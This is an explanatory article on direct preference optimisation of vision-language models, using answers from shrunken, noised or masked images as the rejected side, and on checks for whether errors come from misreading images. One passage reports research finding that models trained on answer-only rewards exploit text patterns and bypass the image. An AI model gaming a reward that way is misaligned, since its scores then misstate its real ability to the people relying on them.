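# Using degraded images as the rejected side in direct preference optimisation of vision-language models

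## How preference training works and where a degraded image comes in

A vision-language model is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. These models often hallucinate, meaning they make statements that the image does not support, such as naming an object that is not there or a number that the table does not contain. One way to reduce hallucination is to train the model on comparisons between a better and a worse answer to the same question. Since 2024, several research groups have produced the worse answer with little effort by giving the model a degraded image, a copy that has lost visual information through shrinking, noise, blur, masking or cropping. In the simplest version, the model writes both answers, so nobody has to write or grade anything.

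### From an image to an answer

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*, set out the steps for LLaVA-1.5, an open model that much of the early work used. A vision encoder, which is a separate neural network for images, and a small projection layer turn the picture into a sequence of vectors. These vectors go into the language model together with the question, which the system has split into tokens (words and fragments of words). The language model then writes the answer one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the part of the answer already written. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

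$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{i}\pi_\theta(y_i\mid y_{<i},x)$$

Here $y$ is the answer, $x$ is the image together with the question, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable weights. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02.

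This procedure doesn't guarantee that the image matters much. The language model has learned from huge amounts of text which words tend to go together, and when the visual signal is weak, those associations can determine the answer. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show this with a picture of a black banana. Adding more noise to the picture lowers the probability of the word "black" and shifts the model towards "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text.

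### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

A preference pair has a chosen item and a rejected item, and training teaches the model to rank the chosen one higher. In an example from *VAPR* (Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2025), the question is how many planes a photograph shows. The chosen answer is that four planes are visible, and the rejected answer is the same sentence with "six" in place of "four". Because only the number differs, the pair teaches little besides the count. If the rejected sentence had also described the white trails behind the planes, the model might have learned to avoid long answers instead, since models learn from differences in length and style as readily as from differences in truth during preference training.

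The older way to use such pairs had two stages. Engineers first trained a separate reward model to predict which answer people would prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward without letting the language model drift too far from its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective of the second stage has an exact solution, and solving that solution for the reward gives

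$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute in practice. In the standard statistical model of preferences, however, only the difference between two rewards counts. Both answers respond to the same input, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which training averages over all pairs and makes as small as possible:

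$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

- $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (the letters stand for "winning" and "losing").
- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this training began.
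- $\beta$ is a positive number that governs how far the model may move away from the reference model.
- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin. At the first step the model and the reference model are identical, so the margin is 0, $\sigma(0)$ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose that after some training the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the reference model and the rejected answer's has fallen by 1. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Zhu and colleagues use, the margin is then 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3, and the loss has dropped to about 0.554.

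| Situation | Change in chosen answer | Change in rejected answer | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Both fall | −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

The last row shows a known weakness. The loss depends only on the difference, so a given increase in that difference improves it just as much when both answers become less likely. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that the likelihood of the chosen answer often falls with image data.

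A pair's effect on the weights is proportional to $\sigma$ of the negative margin, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.43 once the margin reaches 0.3, so pairs that the model already ranks well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues report that a language model can degenerate without this weighting. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model. With $\beta=0.5$, the shifts in the second row would give a margin of 1.5 and a loss of 0.201, so moving further could reduce the loss much less.

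### What the degraded image contributes

Preference pairs cost money when people or large commercial models have to judge the answers. Zhu and colleagues cite a price of 3,000 dollars for 10,000 human-evaluated examples. With a degraded image, running the model twice produces a pair without a judge.

Suppose a model is shown an image of a table of company accounts and asked for the revenue in 2019. At full size, it correctly reads 48.3. When the image is shrunk to a tenth of its width and height, say from 1,200 by 800 pixels to 120 by 80, the digits blur into each other and the model reads 43.8. The answer from the clean image becomes the chosen one and the answer from the shrunken copy the rejected one, so nobody has to look up the true figure. In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) shrink images of tables, among others, by this factor.

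The degraded image can become training data in two ways that are easy to confuse. A response-contrast pair has two different answers, here 48.3 and 43.8, and training scores both under the clean image. The shrunken copy is used only before training, to produce the misreading. An image-contrast pair has one answer, 48.3, which training scores under both images, with the shrunken copy as the rejected input. The model learns that this answer should be more likely when the table is legible than when it is not.

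Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, call the two designs response-oriented and vision-oriented preference learning. They also point out that the term $Z(x)$ depends on the image as well as the question, so it cancels only when both sides of the pair share the same image. The derivation of DPO therefore covers response-contrast pairs but needs an extra assumption for image-contrast pairs.

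### From decoding to training

The idea of playing a clean image off against a spoiled one is older than its use in training. Visual contrastive decoding, the method of Leng and colleagues, changes no weights at all. While the model writes its answer, it runs twice for every token, once with the original image and once with a noised copy, and combines the two sets of raw scores:

$$(1+\alpha)\cdot\text{score}_{\text{clean}}-\alpha\cdot\text{score}_{\text{noised}}$$

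With invented numbers for the black banana, suppose that "black" scores 3.0 under the clean image and 1.0 under the noised one, while "yellow" scores 3.5 and 4.0. Ordinary decoding favours "yellow". With $\alpha=1$, the authors' default, "black" gets 2 × 3.0 − 1.0 = 5.0 and "yellow" gets 2 × 3.5 − 4.0 = 3.0, and the right colour wins. Leng and colleagues reported gains of up to 7.4 points on POPE, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. (The points are in F1, a score that combines precision and recall.)

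Later work has made that result look much less impressive. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, reran the method on the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. On one POPE subset, accuracy rose from 87.1 to 88.6 per cent, but the share of "Yes" answers also rose, from 39.2 to 46.4 per cent, closer to the true share of one half. On another subset, where the model already said "Yes" too often, the method increased that bias and accuracy fell from 80.9 to 78.0 per cent. This happened because the model mostly answered "No" when shown the noised images and seldom hallucinated an object, so subtracting the scores from those images pushed it towards "Yes".

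Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, found the same shift. Visual contrastive decoding raised correct "Yes" answers from 74.4 to 76.6 per cent and false ones from 8.1 to 10.4 per cent, while overall accuracy barely changed. AvisC, a related method they also tested, alters the model's internal visual representations instead of adding noise to the picture. It raised correct "Yes" answers and lowered false ones. This shows that contrast can work, but Chen and colleagues state that degrading the visual input must lower the right answer's score by more than the wrong answer's. The banana example meets this condition, because "black" loses 2.0 and "yellow" gains 0.5.

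Preference pairs could have the same fault. If noise makes a model answer "No" to most yes-or-no questions, most of the rejected answers will be "No", and training will push the model towards "Yes" whatever the picture contains.

Researchers soon moved from using degraded images in decoding to using them in training. In February 2024 Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, used noised images to trigger rejected answers during DPO. A month later Pi, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthening Multimodal Large Language Model with Bootstrapped Preference Optimization*, used a similar method, adding noise to the encoded image, and credited visual contrastive decoding as the inspiration. Both groups took their chosen answers from existing annotated datasets.

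SeVa, which Zhu and colleagues published in April 2024, dropped the annotations and had the model write both the chosen and the rejected answer. They present it as the first attempt at unsupervised preference alignment in vision-language models, which seems fair for the unsupervised part, though rejected answers from distorted images already existed. Huang and colleagues use the same basic method two years later, with shrinking as the main degradation, and add a second variant that checks answers against a key. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) is less closely related and does not use degradation in the usual sense. The model answers once from plain text and once from the same text rendered as an image, and the plain-text answer becomes the chosen one.

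### Why a model can learn from answers it already gives

The chosen answer in a self-made pair is one that the model already gives, and it may be wrong. It is therefore unclear how training on such pairs would improve the model.

Huang and colleagues draw on an explanation from work on text-only models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that the difference in quality between two answers can teach a model more than either answer could alone. They claim that preference training on some natural pairs lifts a model above the level of the chosen answer, even though that answer is no better than what the model can already do, so fine-tuning on it directly does not help or even hurts.

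In a toy experiment by Geng and colleagues, DPO taught a model which way to change its answers but not how far. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open language model, initially put an average of 5.9 bold section headings in each answer. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Using DPO instead to prefer three headings over two raised it to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered the average to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings barely changed it.

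In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model that had not been through preference training. It averaged 57.2 on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following. They took the chosen answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, which averaged 57.5, and the rejected answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, which averaged 45.8. DPO on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average to 63.4. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which used answers from much larger models and about $10,000 of grading by GPT-4o, gave 63.0.

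The 3-billion-parameter Qwen is weaker than the model it helped to train only on average. On the MATH benchmark it scores 63.1 against that model's 31.2, so some of the gain may come simply from good examples. That explanation fits other results from the same study less well. Chosen answers from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, paired with answers from an even smaller Qwen, still raised the average to 59.3, although the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 11.4 points below the model being trained.

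The method also tolerates wrong labels. GPT-4o's judgments matched the rule "the larger model's answer is better" in only 80.5 per cent of pairs, yet relabelling the data with those judgments gave a score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 under the original labels. This gives some support for assuming, without checking, that the clean-image answer is better. But a gap in quality between the two answers does not guarantee that training will help. Pairs that ranked a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model over one of 32 or 14 billion made the Tülu model worse.

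The closest match to the degraded-image recipe is a smaller experiment that trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers over those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Fine-tuning on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain from preference training fits the hypothesis, but it is small at 0.4 points.

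Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, where each model is a direction in space and its accuracy depends on its angle to the true direction. Preference training moves the student along the difference between the better teacher and the worse one. If the teachers' cosines with the true direction are 0.3 and 0.1, the difference has a component of 0.2 in that direction, so it can improve even a student whose own cosine is 0.6. The teachers' errors do little harm because, in high dimensions, they are almost always nearly perpendicular to the student's.

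That last argument fails when the student writes the chosen answers, because the student is then also the better teacher and the two share the same errors. In that case, the theorem's condition holds only if the rejected side contains the student's own errors in a larger proportion, relative to the truth, than the student does. Unrelated errors would not help. That this carries over from linear classifiers to vision-language models is a guess, but it agrees with what Chen and colleagues found for decoding. A shrunken table should be useful to the extent that it exaggerates misreadings the model already makes at full size.

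## Finding out whether a model's errors come from misreading the image

When preference pairs are made from degraded images, the rejected answers are mostly misreadings, and these are the errors the training can correct. A model that reads a table correctly but adds up the wrong column is making a different kind of error. Before building any pairs, it is worth finding out what share of the model's wrong answers are perception errors, which come from misreading the image rather than from faulty reasoning or arithmetic. Researchers have tried several checks, and their results sometimes conflict, partly because the checks measure different things.

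### Sorting wrong answers by cause

The most direct check is to collect wrong answers and read them. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, did this by hand for 200 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They had first trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. The questions came from Geometry3K, MMK12, LogicVista and MathVerse, four benchmarks made up largely of school mathematics, science and logic problems with diagrams. They used four categories:

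- Perception errors, where the model misinterprets the picture, for example by attaching the label *x* to the wrong side of a figure.
- Reasoning errors, where it applies the wrong rule or theorem.
- Calculation errors, where the arithmetic goes wrong.
- Inconsistency errors, where the final answer contradicts the steps before it.

Perception errors made up 67.0 per cent of the errors. In many of these cases, the model did the algebra correctly after misreading the image.

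With 200 answers, chance could move that figure by about 6.5 points either way. The choice of material probably matters more. Only one small model was tested, on diagrams, and the people who sorted its answers were also proposing a training method aimed at perception. The result is good evidence about small open models on this kind of problem, but it doesn't give a general rate.

The answer also depends on where the sorter draws the line between perception and reasoning. *Lost in Perception* (2026), a study of physics and geometry problems, defines perception as recognising the parts of a diagram, their arrangement and the principles they depict, and reasoning as combining these into an answer. This definition of perception is broad, because recognising which physical principle a diagram depicts takes knowledge as well as eyesight. When a model misidentifies an element, builds an explanation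 on that mistake and ends with a wrong quantity, the study counts all three steps as perception errors. A sorter who looked only at the last line would see a wrong number and might blame the arithmetic.

*ThinkWise* (2026), which trains models to judge when long reasoning is worthwhile, adds a category for reasoning that drifts away from the image and follows habits of language instead. Wang and colleagues' scheme would have to count such answers as either perception or reasoning errors. In a sample of 200 errors per model, the share of perception errors was 8.4 points lower after training and the share of drifting answers 6.1 points lower, while reasoning and calculation errors rose by 5.9 and 8.5 points. Because the categories divide up a fixed number of errors, a fall in some shares must raise others, so the trained model may make no more calculation errors than before. But an audit from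 before training will overstate how much a second round of training on perception could achieve.

Lee, Son and colleagues (2026), in *KMMMU*, found many failures that had little to do with perception. They used 3,466 questions from Korean examinations to compare two versions of the open model Qwen3-VL-32B, one that answers directly and one that reasons at length first. When the versions' results differed, it was rarely because only one had read the image. Lee and colleagues examined 25 mathematics and statistics questions that only the direct version got right. In 18 of them, the reasoning version had a partly correct or plausible solution but stopped before giving a complete final answer. A much larger Qwen model read a table correctly but applied the wrong standard because it confused two categories in Korean law, "small vehicle" (defined by engine size) and "passenger vehicle" (defined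 by number of seats). Training with a blurred copy of the table would not have helped with that error.

This comparison can't show what share of the errors are perception errors. Two versions of the same model probably process images in much the same way, so the comparison doesn't reveal misreadings they share. Some other failures are also hard to classify. In engineering and natural science, the reasoning version sometimes mistook a partial visual cue for a familiar device or curve, then reasoned carefully about the wrong thing. Lee and colleagues call this incorrect framing, but Wang and colleagues might well have called it a perception error.

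### Shrinking the images

Another check compares the model's scores on full-size and shrunken images, which requires an answer key but no human sorting. Huang and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on five datasets, shrinking each image to a tenth of its width and height. The last column of the table below shows the gain on full-size images after training on label-free pairs, in which the clean-image answer always counts as the better one. The gain is averaged over three training runs, on HiTab, VQA v2 and GQA.

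| Dataset | Images | Accuracy at full size (%) | Accuracy when shrunk (%) | Drop (points) | Average gain from training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | Tables with nested headings | 67.93 | 33.46 | 34.47 | 2.38 |
| WikiTQ | Tables from Wikipedia | 66.40 | 40.00 | 26.40 | 0.52 |
| VQA v2 | Photographs | 60.00 | 50.55 | 9.45 | 3.78 |
| GQA | Photographs, with multi-step questions | 39.95 | 33.40 | 6.55 | 3.38 |
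| MathVision | Mathematical diagrams and expressions | 24.87 | 23.95 | 0.92 | 0.48 |

Shrinking the images hardly changes scores on MathVision, and the training hardly improves them. Huang and colleagues argue that MathVision's pictures are simple and its difficulty lies in the mathematics, so a small copy contains nearly everything the model needs. They conclude that their method improves the use of visual information, not reasoning in general.

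The other rows make it harder to predict the gain from training using the drop in accuracy. WikiTQ loses 26 points when its images are shrunk, but gains about as little from training as MathVision does. The two photograph datasets, VQA v2 and GQA, lose far less and gain the most. The comparison is partly unfair, because none of the three runs trained on WikiTQ or MathVision, while each of the other datasets had one run on its own data. Without those runs, HiTab's average gain falls to about 1.6 points, but VQA v2 and GQA still gain more than 3. The 3-billion-parameter version of the model, however, gained about 13 points on WikiTQ from the same kind of training. A flat curve is therefore a reason to expect little benefit from training with shrunken images, but a steep curve doesn't mean the benefit will be large.

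A steep drop in score as the images shrink shows that the task needs fine detail, but not that the model misreads that detail at full size, which is what matters for training. On HiTab, shrinking the tables to 40 per cent of their width and height lowers the score by only about half a point, so the full-size images contain more detail than the task needs. Many of the errors at full size must therefore have a cause other than too few pixels.

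A flat curve also doesn't prove that the model reads the images correctly. A large, clean triangle is still legible at a tenth of its size, and a model can attach *x* to the wrong side at any size. This may be why Wang and colleagues found so many perception errors in diagram problems even though shrinking the images barely changed results on MathVision. The model seems to confuse which label belongs to which line, and shrinking the image does little to make that worse.

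A dataset that looks insensitive to one kind of image degradation may be very sensitive to another. In *Thinking with Deltas*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) masked patches of the images in six mainly mathematical benchmarks. The average accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, before further training, fell from 42.9 to 27.5 per cent, and its accuracy on Geometry3K fell from 33.8 to 8.0 per cent. Adding noise instead left the average almost unchanged, at 42.7 per cent. The check should therefore use the same degradation as the planned training.

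### Removing the image

A more drastic version of the test removes the image altogether. Gao and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and, separately, with a variant called DAPO, both of which reward correct answers. They then tested the trained models on the six benchmarks in three ways: with the normal images, with a plain black or white picture in place of each image, and with the question text alone.

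| Training | Normal image (%) | Blank image (%) | Text only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO model kept about 94 per cent of its score when the images were removed, and the DAPO model scored slightly higher than it had with images. Even without images, a trained model can easily beat the 43.0 that the untrained model scored with images.

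Gao and colleagues argue that because the reward in training depends only on the final answer, the models learn to exploit patterns in the text and bypass the image. Their published examples suggest that the benchmarks are also partly responsible, because some questions can be answered correctly without the image. One question asks which of four statements about ammonia synthesis is wrong, which can be answered with ordinary chemistry. Another asks for the area of a shaded parallelogram in a square with a perimeter of 20. Without the picture, the model first calculated 12.5, rejected this because it was not among the options, and chose 25, which was correct.

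In a third example, the question is about a chart of sales in two stores. Given a blank picture, the model listed the same eight sales figures that it listed when it had the real chart. Gao and colleagues call the figures hallucinated, but eight matching numbers are very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The model may have seen this question during earlier training, or the match may have arisen later, when another model, Gemini 3 Pro, condensed the answers for publication. Whatever the reason, a good score on such benchmarks is weak evidence that a model reads images well.

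A model that ignores the image will give much the same answer to the clean and degraded versions. Any difference between the two answers is then mostly chance, so a preference pair that favours the clean-image answer teaches the model nothing about reading images. Questions that the model can answer from the text alone are best left out of the training data.

The untrained Qwen2.5-VL models depend on their images. In *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replaced each image with one that did not belong to the question. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MathVerse fell from 42.77 to 15.78 per cent, and the falls across two model sizes and two benchmarks ranged from 16 to 27 points. With the wrong image, the models still correctly answered between 22 and 28 per cent of the questions they had originally got right. These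 falls are much larger than those Gao and colleagues found, but a wrong image can mislead a model in a way that a missing one cannot, so the difference between the two studies does not measure the effect of training.

Jiang and colleagues also measured which parts of an answer depend on the image. They had the models describe the relevant visual evidence first and then write the reasoning. Keeping each answer fixed, they masked the image and recalculated the probability of every token. For the 7-billion-parameter model on MathVerse, the log-probability fell by an average of 0.2127 per token in the description and 0.0097 in the reasoning, which makes a typical token about 19 per cent less likely in the description and about 1 per cent less likely in the reasoning. The reasoning depends mainly on the description, which the model could still use when the image was masked. This agrees with the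 chain of errors in *Lost in Perception*. If the model misreads a figure at the start, the later steps make little direct use of the image, which could have corrected the mistake.

### Checking where the model attends

Even when a wrong answer clearly comes from how the model handled the image, it can have either of two causes, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish in *P²-DPO*. In a failure of perception, the model doesn't capture the visual evidence because its vision encoder is too weak or it lacks the necessary knowledge from its original training. In a failure of perceptual processing, the model captures the key evidence but still gives the wrong answer.

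The difference matters when a model writes its own training data. In the table of company accounts, the correct figure is 48.3. If the encoder has lost the digits, the model will write 48.3 only by luck, even from the clean image, and the chosen answers will be little better than the rejected ones. If the digits have reached the language model but it gives 43.8 a slightly higher probability than 48.3, a small shift in probabilities may be enough to correct the answer.

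Zhang and colleagues looked for the second kind of failure in LLaVA-1.5-7B, using TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The dataset marks the region that contains each answer. They measured attention, the weight the model gives each patch of the image while answering, and divided the average inside the marked region by the average outside it. The ratio averaged 14.73, so the model generally concentrated on the right place. On questions with a ratio above 14, accuracy was 66.29 per cent, so the model got about a third of them wrong even though it was attending to the right region.

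Attention to a region does not prove that the model captured what was written there. A language model can give a lot of weight to a patch whose vector no longer distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The experiment shows that failing to find the right region doesn't explain these errors, but it doesn't show whether the encoder preserved the digits.

The effect of training is some evidence that part of the problem is how the model uses the visual information it has. After Zhang and colleagues trained the model on preference pairs made from its own answers, accuracy in the high-attention group rose to 70.10 per cent. Standard DPO on answers corrected by people left it at 65.71 per cent, slightly below the starting point. Their method also raised the average attention ratio to 18.71, so more questions may have passed the threshold, and the percentages may not cover quite the same questions. Even if they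 do, a gain of less than 4 points leaves most of the errors uncorrected.

### Perception errors in the newest models

Most direct evidence on training with degraded images comes from open models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, but the much stronger models that existed by late 2026 still had the problem. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 522 questions about things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car will fit between two others or why a man has stopped running after a bus. People answered 93.1 per cent correctly, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, answered 53.6 per cent correctly.

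The study sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. Perception errors accounted for 53 per cent and faulty reasoning for only 5 per cent. In 41 per cent, the model failed to infer something the picture does not show, such as a hidden object or a motive. The perception share is surprisingly high, given that the benchmark excludes questions that become obvious from a sharp close-up. However, the category is broad and includes misjudging sizes and the direction something is facing. The figures also pool all 25 models, so the weaker ones count for more because they fail more often.

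These questions pass the image-removal test. GPT-6 Astra's score on the still-image questions fell from 55.6 to 2.4 per cent without the picture, whereas Gao and colleagues saw a drop of less than 4 points on their benchmarks. Current models can fail to read an image even when they need it to answer the question.

Models also make mistakes on simpler visual tasks. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people each answered correctly from the image alone. GPT-6 Astra again did best among eight models, solving 65.6 per cent in at least one of three attempts. It scored 83.4 per cent on telling fine details apart and 82.5 per cent on structured visual material, but only 27.5 per cent on counting, which was still the highest counting score of the eight.

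Su and colleagues removed questions that models had already mastered, so these scores make the models look worse than they would on ordinary images. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, suggest how much the choice of questions matters. It solved 10.7 per cent of the counting questions in HumanSightBench, even with three attempts. On the counting questions of another test, PerceptionBench, it scored 62.4 per cent, according to *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026), which still leaves more than a third of the answers wrong. PerceptionBench covers ten skills, and the model scored 55.5 per cent on judging depth and 76.7 per cent on locating objects.

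*MarrBench* (2026) tests models on classic computer-vision tasks, such as outlining objects and marking the parts of a page. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100 overall, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol tied at 60.2, but the margins of error are wide enough to make the order uncertain. On one page-layout task, Gemini scored 99.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 18.0, partly because GPT-6.1 Sol labelled headers as body text. That may be a mistake about what counts as a header rather than a misreading of the image. Missed detail is a clearer explanation for an error in a circuit board inspection, where Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol both marked a solder defect but overlooked a thin trace.

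Perception therefore still limits the newest models, but degrading an image would not exaggerate every kind of perceptual error. Shrinking a picture should make a thin trace on a circuit board even easier to miss. It is much less clear that shrinking would make a model more likely to miscount large, plainly visible objects or misjudge whether a car fits into a gap.

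## Generating and filtering the two answers

If a model misreads images, and a degraded copy brings out the same misreadings more often, building response-contrast pairs takes very little code. The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect images with questions about them. The procedure doesn't need correct answers.
2. Let the model answer each question from the clean image. This is the chosen answer.
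3. Degrade the image and let the same model answer the same question again. This is the rejected answer.
4. Filter out pairs that are unlikely to teach anything useful.
5. Train the model with DPO, scoring both answers under the clean image.

SeVa and VisualDeltas follow these steps closely and differ mainly in the filter. Zhang and colleagues' P²-DPO also gives the model extra help with the chosen answer, and it trains on the degraded image for some pairs.

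### Why training drops the degraded image

In the company accounts example, training compares the likelihoods of 48.3 and 43.8 when the model is given the full-size table, although 43.8 came from the shrunken copy. Huang and colleagues give consistency as the reason. People will use the model with clean images, so it should learn to avoid 43.8 when given one.

If training instead scored each answer under the image that produced it, the loss would lower the probability of 43.8 only for the shrunken table. The model could reduce the loss by avoiding that answer whenever a picture is blurred, and continue to misread full-size tables. The term $Z(x)$ from the derivation of DPO would also no longer cancel.

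Scoring both answers under the clean image works only if the model might give the rejected answer when given that image. If it gives 48.3 a probability of 0.5 and 43.8 a probability of 0.4, lowering the second frees a lot of probability for the first. But suppose the degradation was so strong that the model answered "the table is empty", which has a probability of one in a million under the clean image. If training cuts this to one in a hundred million, the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.489 with $\beta=0.1$, even if 48.3 becomes no more likely.

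### Filtering with and without an answer key

Zhu and colleagues built SeVa in 2024 from 16,000 image-question pairs, half about text in photographs and half about book covers. Their only filter discards pairs whose two answers are identical, which left about 8,000. Identical answers provide no training signal in DPO because their log-ratios are always equal, so the margin stays at 0. Discarding them saves computing time, but the filter keeps pairs whose answers differ by one harmless word and pairs in which the degraded image happened to produce the better answer.

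Even so, training on these pairs raised LLaVA-1.5-7B from 30.5 to 37.2 on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades, and LLaVA-1.5-13B from 35.4 to 41.0. The smaller model gained only 0.8 points on POPE, the yes-or-no test for objects, and lost 1.3 on GQA. The trained models also wrote longer answers, so part of the MM-Vet gain may come from GPT-4 giving higher scores to more detailed answers.

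Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training works by making bad tokens less likely. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes word choice more random, and had GPT-4 rate how well the answers agreed with the ones the model gives without sampling. At a temperature of 0.4, the rating rose from 6.28 to 7.32 out of 10 after training. This fits their explanation, although consistent answers can still be wrong.

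VisualDeltas has two versions. The label-free version keeps every pair and assumes that the clean-image answer is better. The label-based version consults an answer key and keeps a pair only if the clean-image answer is right and the degraded-image answer wrong. With 48.3 as the true figure, there are four possible cases:

| From the clean image | From the degraded image | Label-free | Label-based | What the pair teaches |
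|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48.3 (right) | 43.8 (wrong) | Keep | Keep | To avoid a misreading |
| 48.3 (right) | 48.3 (right) | Keep | Drop | Differences in wording or reasoning |
| 46.3 (wrong) | 43.8 (wrong) | Keep | Drop | To prefer one error to another |
| 43.8 (wrong) | 48.3 (right) | Keep | Drop | To prefer the misreading |

On HiTab, whose tables have nested headings, 38.3 per cent of the questions fell into the first row. Huang and colleagues describe the last row as rare and consider pairs with two wrong answers useless. That seems too strict for answers that include several steps of reasoning. The model may read four of five cells correctly from the clean image and only two from the degraded one. Geng and colleagues' results on text suggest that a model can learn from the difference between two imperfect answers.

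Neither version of the filter checks answer length. Huang and colleagues found that the answers from shrunken images were consistently longer, especially in the first row of the table, and that the trained model wrote shorter answers than before. They interpret this as more efficient reasoning. But if the rejected answer is usually longer, a model can lower the loss just by writing shorter answers, and we can't distinguish this from better image reading using these pairs. Matching the two answers for length would add little extra work to either filter.

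### Giving the model a closer look

The quality of an answer generated from the clean image is limited by how well the model already perceives that image. P²-DPO tries to get a better chosen answer from the same model by showing it the important part of the image twice.

The model first receives the question with an instruction to locate the relevant region before answering. A program slides windows of several sizes across the resulting attention map and picks the one where attention stands out most sharply from the surroundings, relative to the window's area. The model then generates the chosen answer from the whole image plus a crop of this region, and the rejected answer from the image with the region partly erased. Training scores both answers given the original image, so the model learns to answer from that image as it would if it also had the crop.

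This depends on the model attending to roughly the right part of the image. Zhang and colleagues checked this on 500 examples using CLIP, a separate model that scores how well an image matches a text. On average, the crop scored 22 per cent higher than the whole image, while a crop from a region that received little of the model's attention scored 7 per cent lower. The crops therefore tend to be relevant to the question, though the CLIP score doesn't show whether they contain the answer.

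For these pairs, P²-DPO adds a loss term that rewards the model for giving the chosen answer a higher probability with the crop than with the region erased. The term compares the same answer under two images, so it resembles an image-contrast pair.

### Pairs that train on the noisy image

P²-DPO makes a second pair from the same image and question, using random noise. It generates the rejected answer from the noisy copy and the chosen answer from the clean image with contrastive decoding, Leng and colleagues' method of subtracting the noisy image's scores from the clean image's. Zhang and colleagues allow only tokens that are already plausible under the clean image, and they use a much weaker setting, with $\alpha=0.1$ instead of 1. At this strength, the method changes an answer only when two tokens are nearly tied. In the invented example of the black banana, "black" would get 1.1 × 3.0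 − 0.1 × 1.0 = 3.2 and "yellow" 1.1 × 3.5 − 0.1 × 4.0 = 3.45, so the wrong colour would still score higher.

Unlike the crop pairs, the noise pairs depart from the last step of the basic procedure, because training scores both answers under the noisy image. The model learns to answer from a noisy image as it would have from a clean one, which improves its reading of clean images only indirectly. Zhang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes that both answers are scored under the original image, so it doesn't cover the noise pairs.

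The amount of noise determines whether the model learns something useful. If the digits in a noisy table are faint but legible, the model learns to make better use of them. If the noise has erased them, the model can only make 48.3 more likely by guessing, and training then rewards a confident statement that the image doesn't support.

Zhang and colleagues tested robustness by adding noise to the POPE images. At a moderate noise level, the trained model's F1 score was more than 4 points higher than the original LLaVA-1.5-7B's. Training on noisy images may not be necessary for such an effect, since Huang and colleagues scored answers using only clean images and still improved accuracy on shrunken tables from 33.46 to 36.43 per cent.

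### Filtering by fluency and probability

P²-DPO uses no answer key. Its filter works with probabilities from the reference model and applies two rules.

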